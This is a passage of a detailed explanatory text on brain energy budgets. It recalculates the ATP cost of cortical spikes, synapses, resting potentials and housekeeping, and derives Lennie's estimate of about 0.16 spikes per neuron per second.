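Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, suspected that squid and mammalian overlap factors differ largely because squid live in cold water and mammalian brains are warm. In their model of a cortical axon, the overlap factor was about 4 at 18 °C, the same as in the squid, and 1.41 at 37 °C. The squid model stops firing above about 28 °C, where its factor is 2.5, but extrapolating to 37 °C gives 1.89. If that extrapolation is sound, temperature accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between Hodgkin's factor and the warm cortical one, and differences between the two animals' channels account for the rest.

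Warmth makes all the channels work faster and the spike shorter. To find out which of these changes reduced the sodium entry, Yu and colleagues held the shape of the spike fixed in the model and changed only the speed of the channels. The overlap was still large when a short spike, as seen in warmth, was combined with slow channels, and it was small when a long spike, as seen in cold, was combined with fast ones. The sodium channel, which shuts itself off shortly after opening, mattered most. When they kept the speed of this shut-off constant, warming the model slightly increased the overlap instead of reducing it.

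The overlap between sodium and potassium currents helps explain some conflicting findings about brief spikes. Shorter spikes used less energy in Yu and colleagues' model, but Carter and Bean found that narrower spikes used more, and Sengupta and colleagues found no clear relationship. If the overlap depends on the timing of the channels, narrower spikes can use either more or less energy. Heating a neuron shortens the spike and makes the sodium channels shut sooner, whereas a neuron that shortens its spike with a strong potassium current may let the two currents overlap.

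A warmer neuron uses less energy per spike but not necessarily less in total, because it fires more often in response to the same input. In the model, the total sodium entering during a constant input was lowest between 37 and 42 °C. Yu and colleagues confirmed in slices of cortex that warming shortened the spikes and raised the firing rate, but their sodium figures came from the model.

### Lennie's axon recalculated

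Changing the overlap factor leaves the rest of the calculation as it was:

| Overlap factor | Basis | Sodium ions per spike | ATP per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Squid giant axon at 18 °C | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁸ |
| 2.3 | Rat pyramidal axon, upper figure | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1.8 | Rat pyramidal axon, lower figure | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1.3 | Rat mossy fibre | 7.7 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |

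With a factor of 1.3, the energy the axon uses per spike falls by about two-thirds, to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. The total energy per spike falls by only about a fifth, because synapses use more than half of it. The later recordings suggest that Lennie's figure for the charge was too high, although he had thought it might be too low because it was at the bottom of the range typical for unmyelinated fibres with the same area.

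For this axon, a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 is probably a better replacement for 4 than the popular mossy-fibre factor, because it comes from the right type of neuron and the right part of it. Human neurons may also differ from rodent ones. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* reports that sodium channels in human pyramidal cells shut off more slowly and less completely than those in mice. On its own, that would increase the overlap, though the human potassium channels also opened faster, and the study was about how quickly neurons respond, not how much energy they use.

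### Where cost stops following area

Ju and colleagues tested the surface-area rule on a model of a cortical axon that split in two up to four times, with branches from 1.27 µm down to 0.2 µm thick. The energy per spike rose almost exactly in proportion to membrane area (as area to the power 1.01) and more slowly than volume (as volume to the power 0.75). So the rule holds for a good deal of branching, as long as all the branches have the same channels and the spike reaches all of them.

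In an unbranched model axon, energy use per unit of surface area was highest where the spike began. It dropped sharply over the first 200 µm, then rose slightly and levelled off. In longer axons, energy use per unit of area at the starting point was up to 15% higher than in a model with no length. These differences hardly affect Lennie's total, since 200 µm is 0.2% of a 100 mm axon.

The number of channels matters more. Adding sodium or potassium channels to the model increased both currents and the energy used per spike. Distributing the sodium channels unevenly, with three times the density in the first 50 µm, made the whole axon use about 20% less energy than one with uniform channels. Real axons do concentrate sodium channels near their starting point, so a formula that assumes uniform membrane could be wrong by a similar amount.

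Branch points can also stop a spike. When the axon in the model divided into two much thicker branches, the current from the thin parent was too weak to charge them both. Conduction failed once each branch was nearly three times as thick as the parent at 5 spikes per second, or a little over twice as thick at 60. The branches beyond a failed junction use very little energy, so the formula overstates the energy used wherever spikes fail to get through. *The energy cost of action potential propagation in dopamine neurons* describes a model of cells with enormous axons, in which spikes became less efficient in the outermost branches and in neurons with more levels of branching. A single overlap factor measured near the cell body would therefore be too low for the whole tree, and the formula would understate the energy used.

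Halving an axon's diameter halves the energy each spike uses, but an axon can only be so thin and still carry spikes reliably. Ju and colleagues cite an anatomical survey in which the thinnest axons that carry spikes were 0.08–0.2 µm across. They also cite simulations in which the limit for pyramidal cells was 0.15 µm, because in thinner axons the random opening and closing of individual channels disrupts the signal. Lennie's average axon is twice as thick as this simulated limit. Small axons also charge and discharge differently from large ones, which could change the shape of their spikes, but Brunner, Arszovszki and colleagues recorded from small hippocampal axons and found that the axons offset this effect (*Axons compensate for biophysical constraints of variable size*, 2024).

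Ju and colleagues have a more basic objection, that counting sodium ions underestimates the energy of a spike by 20–70%. They instead added up the energy lost as currents flow across the membrane and along the axon. Yet in their own model, three sodium ions coming in and three potassium ions going out release about 7.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, slightly less than the cell gets from one ATP, so one ATP for every three sodium ions ought to be enough. Their total also includes the energy supplied by a current injected into the model axon, which may explain part of the difference. In a living neuron, that current would come from synapses or from the previous stretch of axon, and an energy budget would already have counted its energy there. They also mention a rival method that counts potassium ions, at two per ATP. If equal numbers of sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane, that method gives an estimate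 50% higher than counting sodium does.

### The price of speed

Thin axons use less energy, but thick ones have their own advantage, which is mainly speed. A spike advances because current from the active stretch flows down the core of the axon and charges the membrane ahead. Doubling the diameter cuts the resistance of the core to a quarter but only doubles the membrane to be charged, so the spike travels faster. The speed of an unmyelinated axon increases roughly with the square root of its diameter, as *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* confirms in simulations.

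For an axon of a given length, the energy per spike is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the speed. To double the speed, an unmyelinated axon has to be four times as thick, so it uses four times the ATP per spike and occupies sixteen times the volume. If Lennie's axon were 1.2 µm thick instead of 0.3 µm, each spike would use about 10⁹ ATP in the axon even with an overlap factor of 1.3, which is a third of the neuron's supply per second. The extra volume would also push the neurons further apart, so signals would have further to travel.

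Extra sodium channels can make an axon conduct faster without making it thicker, but they also increase its energy use. *Saltatory conduction in unmyelinated axons* simulated an axon 0.1 µm thick and found that both its speed and its energy use depended on the density of sodium channels. Clustering the same number of channels changed neither. Hallermann and colleagues give a similar explanation for the inefficiency of the pyramidal cell's axon, which they say uses extra energy to carry rapid trains of spikes reliably. An axon that used as little energy as possible per spike might fail to transmit some of them.

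Another disadvantage of thin axons is that the mitochondria supplying them with ATP can slow their spikes. *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation*, a 2025 study, examined unmyelinated axons 0.2–0.7 µm thick in the song circuits of canaries. Mitochondria take up a large part of the narrowest axons, leaving less room for current to flow. In the study's model, a spike slowed to about half its speed as it passed mitochondria that filled most of the axon's width.

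### Does myelin save energy?

Myelin changes how an axon's speed and energy use depend on its diameter. The sheath consists of many layers of membrane wrapped around the axon, which act as capacitors in series and so store less charge than a single layer would. For an axon 0.77 µm thick with six wraps, the capacitance per millimetre is about a twelfth of what it would be without myelin. A thicker axon normally has proportionately more wraps, which cancel out its larger circumference, so its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same. Its speed rises almost in proportion to its diameter. Thickening a myelinated axon therefore makes it faster with almost no increase in the ATP each spike uses, although the axon takes up more space.

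The optic nerve of a 12-day-old rat is still being myelinated, so it contains both myelinated and unmyelinated axons. The unmyelinated axons are about 0.3 µm thick and the myelinated ones 0.77 µm. Over the nerve's 5.5 mm length, an unmyelinated axon has a capacitance of 52 picofarads and a myelinated one about 12. If the overlap factor is the same for both, a spike in the myelinated axon uses 23% as much ATP as one in the unmyelinated axon, even though the myelinated axon is more than twice as thick.

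Lennie found a much smaller saving for axons within the human cortex, some of which have myelin, though he did not know how many. For his paper, Häusser and Arnd Roth simulated a myelinated axon 100 mm long and found that a spike let in 1.8 × 10⁹ sodium ions, 76% as many as in the unmyelinated axon. But the unmyelinated figure includes the squid's overlap factor, while the myelinated one comes from a simulation with its own channels. With a factor of 1.3, the unmyelinated axon takes in 7.7 × 10⁸ sodium ions, less than half as many as the simulated myelinated one. The 76% therefore does not hold once the overlap factor changes, and comparing the two kinds of axon would require simulating both with the same up-to-date channels.

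The saving per spike also leaves out the energy needed to make the myelin. Cells called oligodendrocytes make the sheaths, and most of the ATP this takes goes into synthesising fats. An axon 1 µm thick would have to fire about 19 million spikes to save as much energy as it took to make its myelin. At the average firing rate of guinea pig optic nerve axons, about 4.3 spikes a second, that would take around seven weeks.

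Maintaining oligodendrocytes, the cells that form the myelin, is the larger problem. According to *From BBB to PPP*, a review of their energy needs, they use much less energy than neurons. But they must maintain their resting potentials whether or not the axons inside their sheaths are firing. If one cell supplies 14 sheaths, each axon would have to fire more than about 12 times a second to save more energy on spikes than its share of the cell's resting potential uses. With the leakier cells found in some experiments, the threshold would be 50 to 70 times a second. Only the thickest axons in the optic nerve fire often enough to exceed the lower threshold, so in most optic nerve axons myelin speeds up signals but uses more energy than it saves.

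By the same calculation, spikes in an adult optic nerve with all its axons myelinated use about 1% as much energy as resting potentials. White matter uses less energy than grey matter mainly because it has so few synapses. The lower energy use of its spikes contributes much less to the difference. Sources disagree about how white matter uses the rest of its energy. *Axons* attributes most of it to firing spikes and restoring the resting potential, whereas *Current Insights Into Oligodendrocyte Metabolism*, a 2022 review, attributes 82.3% to non-signalling work by glia, the brain's supporting cells, such as making proteins and fats.

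An energy budget for the cortex that allows for myelin must therefore include both any energy it saves and the ATP used by the cells that maintain it. Myelin on local axons may reduce the energy each spike uses, but at the low average firing rates that Lennie estimates, those cells could use more than the axons save.

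## Dividing the cortical budget among its uses

A spike uses ATP at synapses as well as to recharge the axon, and cells also use ATP to maintain their resting potentials and for general upkeep. To find out how much of the cortex's 4.5 watts of ATP is left for spikes, researchers draw up an energy budget, which lists how much each process uses.

Researchers build the budget from the bottom up. For each process, they count the ions it moves or the molecules it remakes and convert that count to ATP. They multiply this by how often the process happens, add up the results for all the processes, and compare the total with the measured rate of energy use. If the two differ greatly, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

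### The rodent budget

Most later budgets start from Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. Its basic unit is the vesicle, a packet of about 4,000 molecules of glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter. When a synapse releases one vesicle, cells use ATP in several ways:

- Fast channels in the receiving cell let in about 200,000 sodium ions, which take 67,000 ATP to remove.
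- Slower channels, called NMDA receptors, let in 180,000 sodium ions and 10,000 calcium ions. The cell swaps each calcium ion for three more sodium ions, so it has 210,000 sodium ions to remove, at 70,000 ATP.
- Chemical signalling inside the receiving cell uses about 3,000 ATP.
- Removing the calcium that triggered the release uses 12,000 ATP in the sending cell.
- Opening the vesicle and forming it again uses about 800 ATP.
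- Collecting, processing and repacking the glutamate uses 11,000 ATP.

Each vesicle released uses about 164,000 ATP in total, more than four-fifths of it for pumping out ions that enter the receiving cell. A neuron in the rat cortex has about 8,000 output synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a vesicle when a spike arrives, so one spike releases 2,000 vesicles, which use 3.3 × 10⁸ ATP. Carrying the spike through the neuron uses another 3.8 × 10⁸ ATP, if the overlap factor is 4.

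The resting potential needs a different calculation, because its cost depends on time and not on spikes. If the pump exactly offsets the leak at a steady voltage V,

ATP per second = 1 / (e × R × [3 / (V_Na − V) + 2 / (V − V_K)])

where e is the charge of one ion and R is the input resistance, which is lower in a leakier cell. V_Na and V_K are the voltages at which sodium and potassium would stop flowing, and the 3 and the 2 are the numbers of sodium and potassium ions the pump moves per ATP. With R at 200 million ohms, V at −70 millivolts, V_Na at +50 and V_K at −100, a neuron uses 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP a second. The same formula gives 1.0 × 10⁸ for a glial cell, and the rat cortex has about one glial cell per neuron.

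The last input is the firing rate, which Attwell and Laughlin set at 4 spikes a second. At that rate, the spike-related items use 2.85 × 10⁹ ATP per neuron per second, and the resting potentials bring the total to 3.29 × 10⁹. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* sets out this sum. The table gives the breakdown and the 2012 revision by Howarth and colleagues, in units of 10⁸ ATP per neuron per second.

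| Use | 2001 amount | 2001 share | 2012 amount | 2012 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 15.4 | 47% | 4.8 | 21% |
| Effects of glutamate on receiving cells | 11.2 | 34% | 11.2 | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 4.4 | 13% | 4.4 | 20% |
| Transmitter release | 1.0 | 3% | 1.0 | 5% |
| Transmitter recycling | 0.9 | 3% | 0.9 | 4% |
| Total | 33 | | 22 | |

A gram of rat cortex holds about 92 million neurons, so the 2001 total comes to 30 µmol of ATP per gram per minute. Attwell and Laughlin added 10 µmol for housekeeping, the upkeep that cells need whether or not they signal. The resulting 40 µmol is in the middle of the measured range of 33–50 µmol.

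This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on uncertain inputs. Studies of freely moving rats had found average firing rates between 1.5 and 4 spikes a second, and Attwell and Laughlin used the top of the range, reasoning that laboratory animals see and do little. At 1.5 spikes a second, signalling would use only 14 µmol per gram per minute, and the total with housekeeping would be 24, well short of the measurements. Published values for the current through a single cortical synapse differed more than tenfold, so Attwell and Laughlin relied mainly on better measurements from other parts of the brain. Treating every neuron as excitatory mattered much less, since the total would fall by only 3% even if inhibitory synapses used no energy on their receiving cells.

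### Why synapses overtook spikes

Howarth and colleagues changed one number, lowering the overlap factor from 4 to 1.24. This cut the estimated energy needed to carry a spike by 69%, to 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP. Synapses became the largest item in the budget because the estimate for spikes had fallen, not because anyone had found that synapses used more energy than before.

The revision made the fit with measurement worse. Signalling now came to 20.4 µmol per gram per minute. With housekeeping at a quarter of the total, the total was 27.2, below the measured range. Howarth and colleagues suggested that housekeeping was the most likely source of the gap. If housekeeping made up half of the total instead of a quarter, the total would be 40.7.

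Karbowski argues instead that early budgets gave synapses too small a share because they assumed that too few of them release transmitter. (He includes Lennie's budget in this criticism, although synaptic currents were already the largest item in Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike.) His earlier paper, *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), had fitted a model to measurements of glucose use and synapse density, and got a release probability of 0.45 for the rat's visual cortex instead of 0.25. Putting 0.45 into the 2012 budget raises the energy used at synapses by 80% and brings signalling back to 30 µmol per gram per minute, of which synapses use more than 70%. Either more energy for housekeeping or a higher release probability would therefore close the gap, and we can't tell from the total which is right.

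The location of mitochondria provides a separate check, since cells tend to keep them where they need ATP. In the visual cortex, 62% of mitochondria are in dendrites, 36% in axons and their endings, and 2% in glia. The 2001 budget predicted that these places use 53%, 42% and 5% of the energy. The 2012 overlap factor of 1.24 lowers the prediction for axons and their endings to about 22%, which is too low. A factor of 2, in line with recordings from pyramidal cells' axons, gives about 29%. The test is rough because mitochondria also power housekeeping, but it suggests that a factor of 1.24 underestimates the energy axons use.

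### Scaling the cost to human neurons

Attwell and Laughlin expected synapses to use a larger share of the brain's energy in people than in rodents. Neurons are three to ten times less dense in the human cortex than in the rodent cortex, while synapses are about as dense, so each human neuron must have several times as many synapses. They calculated that a tenfold difference in synapses per neuron would raise the share of energy used on glutamate's effects from 34% to about 74%.

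Lennie worked out the cost of a human spike in detail. He assumed that individual synapses are the same in rats and people, and scaled up the number of synapses and the length of the axons and dendrites:

- synapses per neuron: 7 × 10⁸ per mm³ ÷ 40,000 neurons per mm³ = 17,500
- vesicles per spike, if half the synapses fail to release one: 8,750
- currents in the receiving cells: 8,750 × 140,000 = 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP
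- release and recycling of transmitter: 2.1 × 10⁸ ATP
- carrying the spike through axon, dendrites and cell body: 9.2 × 10⁸ ATP

The sum is 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, which is 3.3 times the 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP of a rat's spike. A human spike uses more ATP mainly because it releases more than four times as many vesicles. The human neuron has more synapses, and Lennie assumed that half of them release a vesicle on each spike, compared with a quarter in the rat budget. With a quarter, a human spike would use 1.6 × 10⁹ ATP. If only a fifth of the synapses failed, as some recordings at low firing rates suggest, it would use 3.2 × 10⁹. Halving the overlap factor to 2 would lower Lennie's figure to 1.9 × 10⁹, a smaller change than either of these.

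Human synapses could also differ from rat synapses. A human neuron has more membrane and is leakier, so the same current changes its voltage less. If human synapses change the voltage as much as rat synapses do, they must pass more current, and Lennie's figure is too low.

His synapse count per neuron is above the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000, though that range covers the whole brain, which has many small cells. Published synapse densities for the cortex agreed well when he wrote, at 6–8 × 10⁸ per mm³. The table shows how the energy used per spike changes if the true density is a half or a quarter of his, with axon length and everything else unchanged.

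| Synapses per mm³ | Synapses per neuron | ATP per spike | ATP per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10⁸ | 17,500 | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 130,000 |
| 3.5 × 10⁸ | 8,750 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 190,000 |
| 1.75 × 10⁸ | 4,375 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 290,000 |

With a lower density of synapses, each spike would use less energy, so the cortex could sustain more spikes. But each spike would reach fewer synapses, so the energy used to carry it along the axon would be divided among fewer synaptic events. At a quarter of Lennie's density, a given amount of ATP would support nearly twice as many spikes but less than half as many synaptic events. An estimate of the brain's operations per second based on synaptic events would therefore be lower, even though the firing rate would be higher.

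Two comparisons bear on Lennie's estimate of synapse density, and they conflict. Karbowski divided the cortex's glucose use by its number of synapses and got the equivalent of 1.6–2.8 × 10⁵ ATP per second for each synapse in primates, a figure that includes the energy used by axons and upkeep. Lennie's figures give 1.7 × 10⁵, but a quarter of his density would give about 7 × 10⁵, far above that range. Karbowski also relied on published synapse counts, so this comparison would not reveal an error common to those counts.

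The other comparison is with the number of synaptic transmissions needed to make a neuron fire. In a closed network, neurons on average receive as many vesicles per spike as they send, so Lennie's figures imply 8,750. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* derives the number in two ways and gets 2,500 and 2,000, which would require fewer synapses or less reliable ones than Lennie assumes. At 2,500 vesicles per spike, Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike would be 1.3 × 10⁹ ATP molecules.

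The number of neurons is more uncertain than the number of synapses, with estimates between 11,000 and 60,000 per mm³, but it affects the energy estimate less. If there are more neurons, each has fewer synapses and less axon, so one spike from every neuron in a cubic millimetre uses about 9 × 10¹³ ATP molecules regardless of how many neurons there are.

### What the cortex uses between spikes

Lennie estimated the energy available for spikes by working down from the cortex's total consumption of 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. He allotted half of it to the sodium pump, then subtracted what the pump uses to maintain resting potentials.

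Researchers estimate the sodium pump's share of the brain's energy use by blocking the pump with ouabain, a plant poison. Brain tissue treated with ouabain uses about half as much energy as before, and the remaining energy must go to something other than pumping sodium. Published values for the pump's share range from 40% to 60%.

Lennie estimated the energy used to maintain resting potentials by multiplying the rat figures by the ratio of human to rat membrane area. This gives 8.6 × 10⁸ ATP a second for a human neuron and about 3.1 × 10⁸ for an astrocyte, a common type of glial cell. At densities of 40,000 neurons and 38,000 glial cells per mm³, maintaining resting potentials across the whole cortex uses 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP a minute, about three-quarters of it in neurons. That leaves only 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP a minute for the ion flows that spikes cause.

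The next table compares the three budgets as shares of total energy use, with housekeeping included.

| Use | Attwell and Laughlin, rat | Howarth and colleagues, rat | Lennie, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying spikes | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| Synapses | 30% | 44% | 8% |
| Resting potentials | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Housekeeping | 25% | 25% | 49% |

In Lennie's budget, everything connected with spikes uses about 13% of the cortex's energy, or 0.6 of its 4.5 watts. He gets this share by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so small errors in either change it a great deal. Spikes would get under 2% of the total if the pump's share were 40%, and more than 21% if it were 60%. If resting potentials used 30% more than he estimated, nothing would be left for spikes. Lennie thought his resting figure might be too low, because most recordings had found neurons to be leakier than he assumed.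 Attwell and Laughlin argued that the electrode may damage the membrane in such recordings, and that some of the apparent leak comes from synaptic activity that the budget has already counted.

There is evidence that Lennie's resting figure is too high. His budget implies that silencing every neuron in the cortex would save only about 13% of its energy. But Herculano-Houzel reports that anaesthesia lowers the brain's energy use by about 45%, and Attwell and Laughlin cite studies in which coma roughly halved it. Neurons in an unconscious brain still maintain their resting potentials, and many still fire. Unless anaesthetics also reduce housekeeping or the leak, spikes and synapses must use several times the share that Lennie gave them. Other methods also suggest that their share is larger. *The restless brain* reports estimates that 60–80% of the brain's energy is used for signalling triggered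 by spikes, though it advises caution about their basis. Karbowski cites work on rats and people in which activity-related energy use was about four times all other use.

Glia use a small part of the energy in all these budgets. In the rat figures, they use about 5% of the energy for signalling, including what they need to take up glutamate. In Lennie's scaling, maintaining their resting potentials alone takes 10% of the cortex's total energy. Glia contain 2% of the mitochondria in the visual cortex, which would fit the lower figure better.

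The balance between resting potentials and spikes also depends on the type of neuron. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues assign 54% of signalling energy to resting potentials and 17% to spikes. Most of the signalling energy goes to granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each but have long axons to keep charged. A large Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but there are 274 granule cells for each Purkinje cell.

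The cerebellum also shows how an energy budget can expose a bad assumption. Howarth and colleagues had little direct information about how leaky the granule cell's axon is, but they could rule out its being as leaky as the cell body. If it were, signalling alone would need 44.9 µmol of ATP per gram per minute, more than twice the 20.5 the tissue uses in total. Comparing a budget's total with measured energy use works well for finding errors of this size, but it is much less useful for choosing between a housekeeping share of 25% and one of 50%.

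### Housekeeping

That range of 25–50% appears in almost every discussion of the subject, and much of it comes from a single measurement. With the sodium pump blocked, the rodent brain uses roughly 10 µmol of ATP per gram per minute, about half of the 21 µmol that the whole brain normally uses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that grey matter needs the same amount for housekeeping, which is a quarter of its total of 40 µmol. The human cortex uses only 12 µmol per gram per minute in total, so the estimate for people depends on whether housekeeping uses the same amount per gram as in rodents or the same share of the total. The same amount would be five-sixths of the human total, while the quarter share found in rodent grey matter would be only 3 µmol. Lennie's figure of half is a compromise between these, and lowering it to a quarter would roughly triple the energy left for spikes.

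If researchers knew which processes make up housekeeping, they could work out its energy use in human tissue process by process. Attwell and Laughlin considered the obvious candidates. A rat brain replaces about 0.6% of its protein every hour, and joining each amino acid to the next takes about four ATP, so this uses only 0.4 µmol of ATP per gram per minute. Replacing and arranging the fats in membranes might use another 1 µmol. Together these explain about a seventh of the 10 µmol that housekeeping uses. Mitochondria also waste some of their fuel because protons leak across their inner membranes. In other tissues this leak accounts for 20% of resting energy use, but nobody had measured it in the brain.

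Engl and colleagues estimate, from experiments that block the sodium pump, that non-signalling processes account for about 45% of the living brain's baseline energy use. They point out that many budgets assume considerably less. To find out where this energy goes, they blocked the main housekeeping processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the change in oxygen with a fine electrode. Because they used one method throughout, their results can be compared with each other, unlike earlier figures from different laboratories. But young brains are still growing, so their energy needs may differ from an adult's.

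Actin, a protein that forms part of the cell's internal skeleton, shows how uncertain the individual items in the budget are. Its filaments use ATP as they constantly add units at one end and lose them at the other. *Cytoskeletal Arrest*, a 2021 review, reports estimates of actin's share of neuronal ATP from under 1% to over 50%. One study found that recycling vesicles, including the actin involved, used no more than 1% of a synapse's ATP. In another, blocking actin assembly in neurons from chick embryos cut their oxygen use by more than half. Embryonic cells are building a lot of new skeleton, which may raise the energy they spend on actin. Blocking actin also suppresses receptors for excitatory transmitters, so part of the drop probably came from reduced signalling. Any experiment that blocks one process and attributes the whole fall in oxygen use to it may overestimate that process's energy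 use in the same way.

### Computation and communication

The budgets so far sort energy by the cellular process that uses it, but William Levy and Victoria Calvert sorted it by purpose. The figures of 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, a 35-fold difference, come from their 2021 audit, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. Their 2020 paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at over 20 times that.

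Levy and Calvert define communication as moving information from one place to another without changing it, and computation as transforming an input into an output. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) gives the optic nerve, which carries visual signals from the eye to the brain, as an example of communication. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating or predicting some hidden quantity from its inputs, then expressing the estimate in the length of the intervals between its spikes. On this view, the energy used by axons and synaptic terminals counts as communication, even though it is essential to the computation of the brain as a whole.

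The third large item in Levy and Calvert's audit is building synapses, including growing new membrane and transporting materials. According to *Brain power*, they assign it 27% of the cortex's power. The figures fit together if "cortex" includes the white matter beneath it. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which uses a budget of this kind to estimate the power consumption of simulated neurons, gives cortical grey matter 3.09 watts of ATP and white matter 1.85, for a total of 4.94 watts. Building synapses would take 27% of that, or 1.3 watts. Adding 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 for computation gives 4.9 watts, close to the total. Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts for communication therefore cover more tissue than Lennie's 4.5 watts, which are for grey matter alone.

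Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the physical minimum, known as the Landauer limit. The 2020 figures give a roughly similar ratio. Dividing 0.2 watts among 19 billion neurons gives each about 10⁻¹¹ watts. Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron handles a little over 7 bits a second, so each bit takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 5 × 10⁸ times the Landauer limit.

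The size of the gap depends on which energy and which bits are counted. Including communication would make the energy per bit more than 20 times higher and the gap about 10¹⁰. Treating every change in a receiving cell's voltage as computation would mean counting all synaptic currents, which by Lennie's figures use about 0.3 watts, three times Levy and Calvert's 2021 figure for computation.

Levy had divided the energy differently a few years earlier. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) also began with a gap of more than 10⁸, but attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication and concluded that one aspect of its computation comes close to the physical limit. In the 2021 audit, communication takes about 97% of the energy used for communication and computation combined, so computation's share is more than a thousand times larger than in 2014. Removing 99.998% of the energy would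 only shrink a gap of 10⁸ to about 2,000, so the rest of the 2014 reduction must come from a change in what counts as a computation. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts cortical computation at the Landauer limit, leaving no gap.

An estimate of the brain's computing power that divides the 0.1 watts by the energy used per spike would give far too few spikes. Lennie's figure of 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike includes the energy used by the axon and the synaptic terminals, which Levy and Calvert count as communication. The 0.1 watts therefore excludes most of the energy that the cortex uses for spikes.

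## Finding the firing rate the cortex can afford

From his energy budget, Lennie worked out the sustainable firing rate as follows:

- ATP made by the cortex: 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules per minute
- half of that, for the sodium pump: 1.7 × 10²¹
- minus 1.3 × 10²¹ for resting potentials: 3.9 × 10²⁰, allowing for rounding
- ÷ 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike: 1.8 × 10¹¹ spikes per minute, or 3.0 × 10⁹ per second
- ÷ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons: 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

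A single neuron's share of the cortex's ATP is about 3.0 × 10⁹ molecules a second, and the sodium pump uses 1.5 × 10⁹ of them. Maintaining the resting potentials of the neuron and its share of glia takes 1.15 × 10⁹ of the pump's ATP. The remaining 3.4 × 10⁸ is less than a sixth of what one spike needs, so the average neuron can fire about once every six seconds.

A spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP in total, but Lennie divides by 2.2 × 10⁹ because he is allocating only the sodium pump's ATP. Releasing and recycling transmitter takes another 2 × 10⁸ or so per spike, which he counts in the other half of the cortex's energy budget. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), which reconstructs the calculation, calls using the lower figure "an error, but a small one". The choice is consistent, though, and dividing by 2.4 × 10⁹ would lower the result only to 0.14.

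### A small difference between two large numbers

The weak point, as in the budget itself, is the subtraction. In symbols, with every quantity per neuron per second,

firing rate = (s × T − R) / E

where T is the total ATP supply, s is the sodium pump's share of it, R is the ATP spent on resting potentials and E is the pump's cost per spike. Because s × T is only about 30% larger than R, cutting the cost of resting potentials by 10% raises the firing rate by a third, to 0.21. Each percentage point on the pump's share adds about 0.014.

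Lennie tested his other inputs too, changing one at a time:

| Change to the inputs | Spikes per neuron per second |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Sodium pump uses 40% of the energy instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Sodium pump uses 60% | 0.30 |
| Cortex uses 0.60 µmol of glucose per gram per minute instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 20% of synapses fail to release transmitter instead of 50% | 0.12 |
| 80% of synapses fail | 0.24 |
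| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker, in the same total volume | 0.26 |
| All axons within the cortex have myelin | 0.18 |
| Spikes in stellate cells, a minority type of neuron, cost half as much | 0.17 |

Individual sources of uncertainty can move the result to between about an eighth of his estimate and three times it. His conclusion that no single source has a large effect is fair if "large" means enough to push the rate above one spike a second.

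The estimated firing rate depends more on inputs that change how much energy is left for spikes than on the energy each spike uses. Even the result for thicker axons comes mainly from the energy needed to maintain resting potentials. With the volume fixed, thicker axons and dendrites have 20% less membrane, so neurons use a fifth less energy at rest, which leaves about 50% more ATP for spikes.

Lennie also combined several assumptions that all favour a higher rate. He assumed that only a quarter of synapses release transmitter on each spike, that a quarter of axons are myelinated, that axons and dendrites are 25% thicker, that glucose use is higher, at 0.50, and that the pump receives 60% of the energy. Together, these assumptions nearly quadruple the energy left for spikes and reduce the energy each spike uses by about 40%, which raises the rate to 0.94.

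Another way to check the answer is to start from an estimate of the share of the cortex's energy that spikes and synapses use, instead of subtracting. If they used all of the ATP, each neuron could fire 3.0 × 10⁹ ÷ 2.4 × 10⁹, or 1.25, spikes per second, so the firing rate is 1.25 times the share. If the 45% fall in energy use under anaesthesia came entirely from lost spikes, those spikes alone would amount to 0.56 per neuron per second. The 65% share in Attwell and Laughlin's rat budget would give 0.8. AI Impacts quotes a 2001 estimate by Laughlin that signalling uses 80% of the energy in mammalian cortex, which would give 1.0. AI Impacts concludes that Lennie's estimate could be too low for this reason by a factor of eight at most, and that cortical neurons are unlikely to fire much more than once a second on average.

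These alternatives all give rates above 0.16 spikes per second, so Lennie's estimate is better read as "below about one" than as a measurement accurate to two digits.

### Newer figures for spikes and synapses

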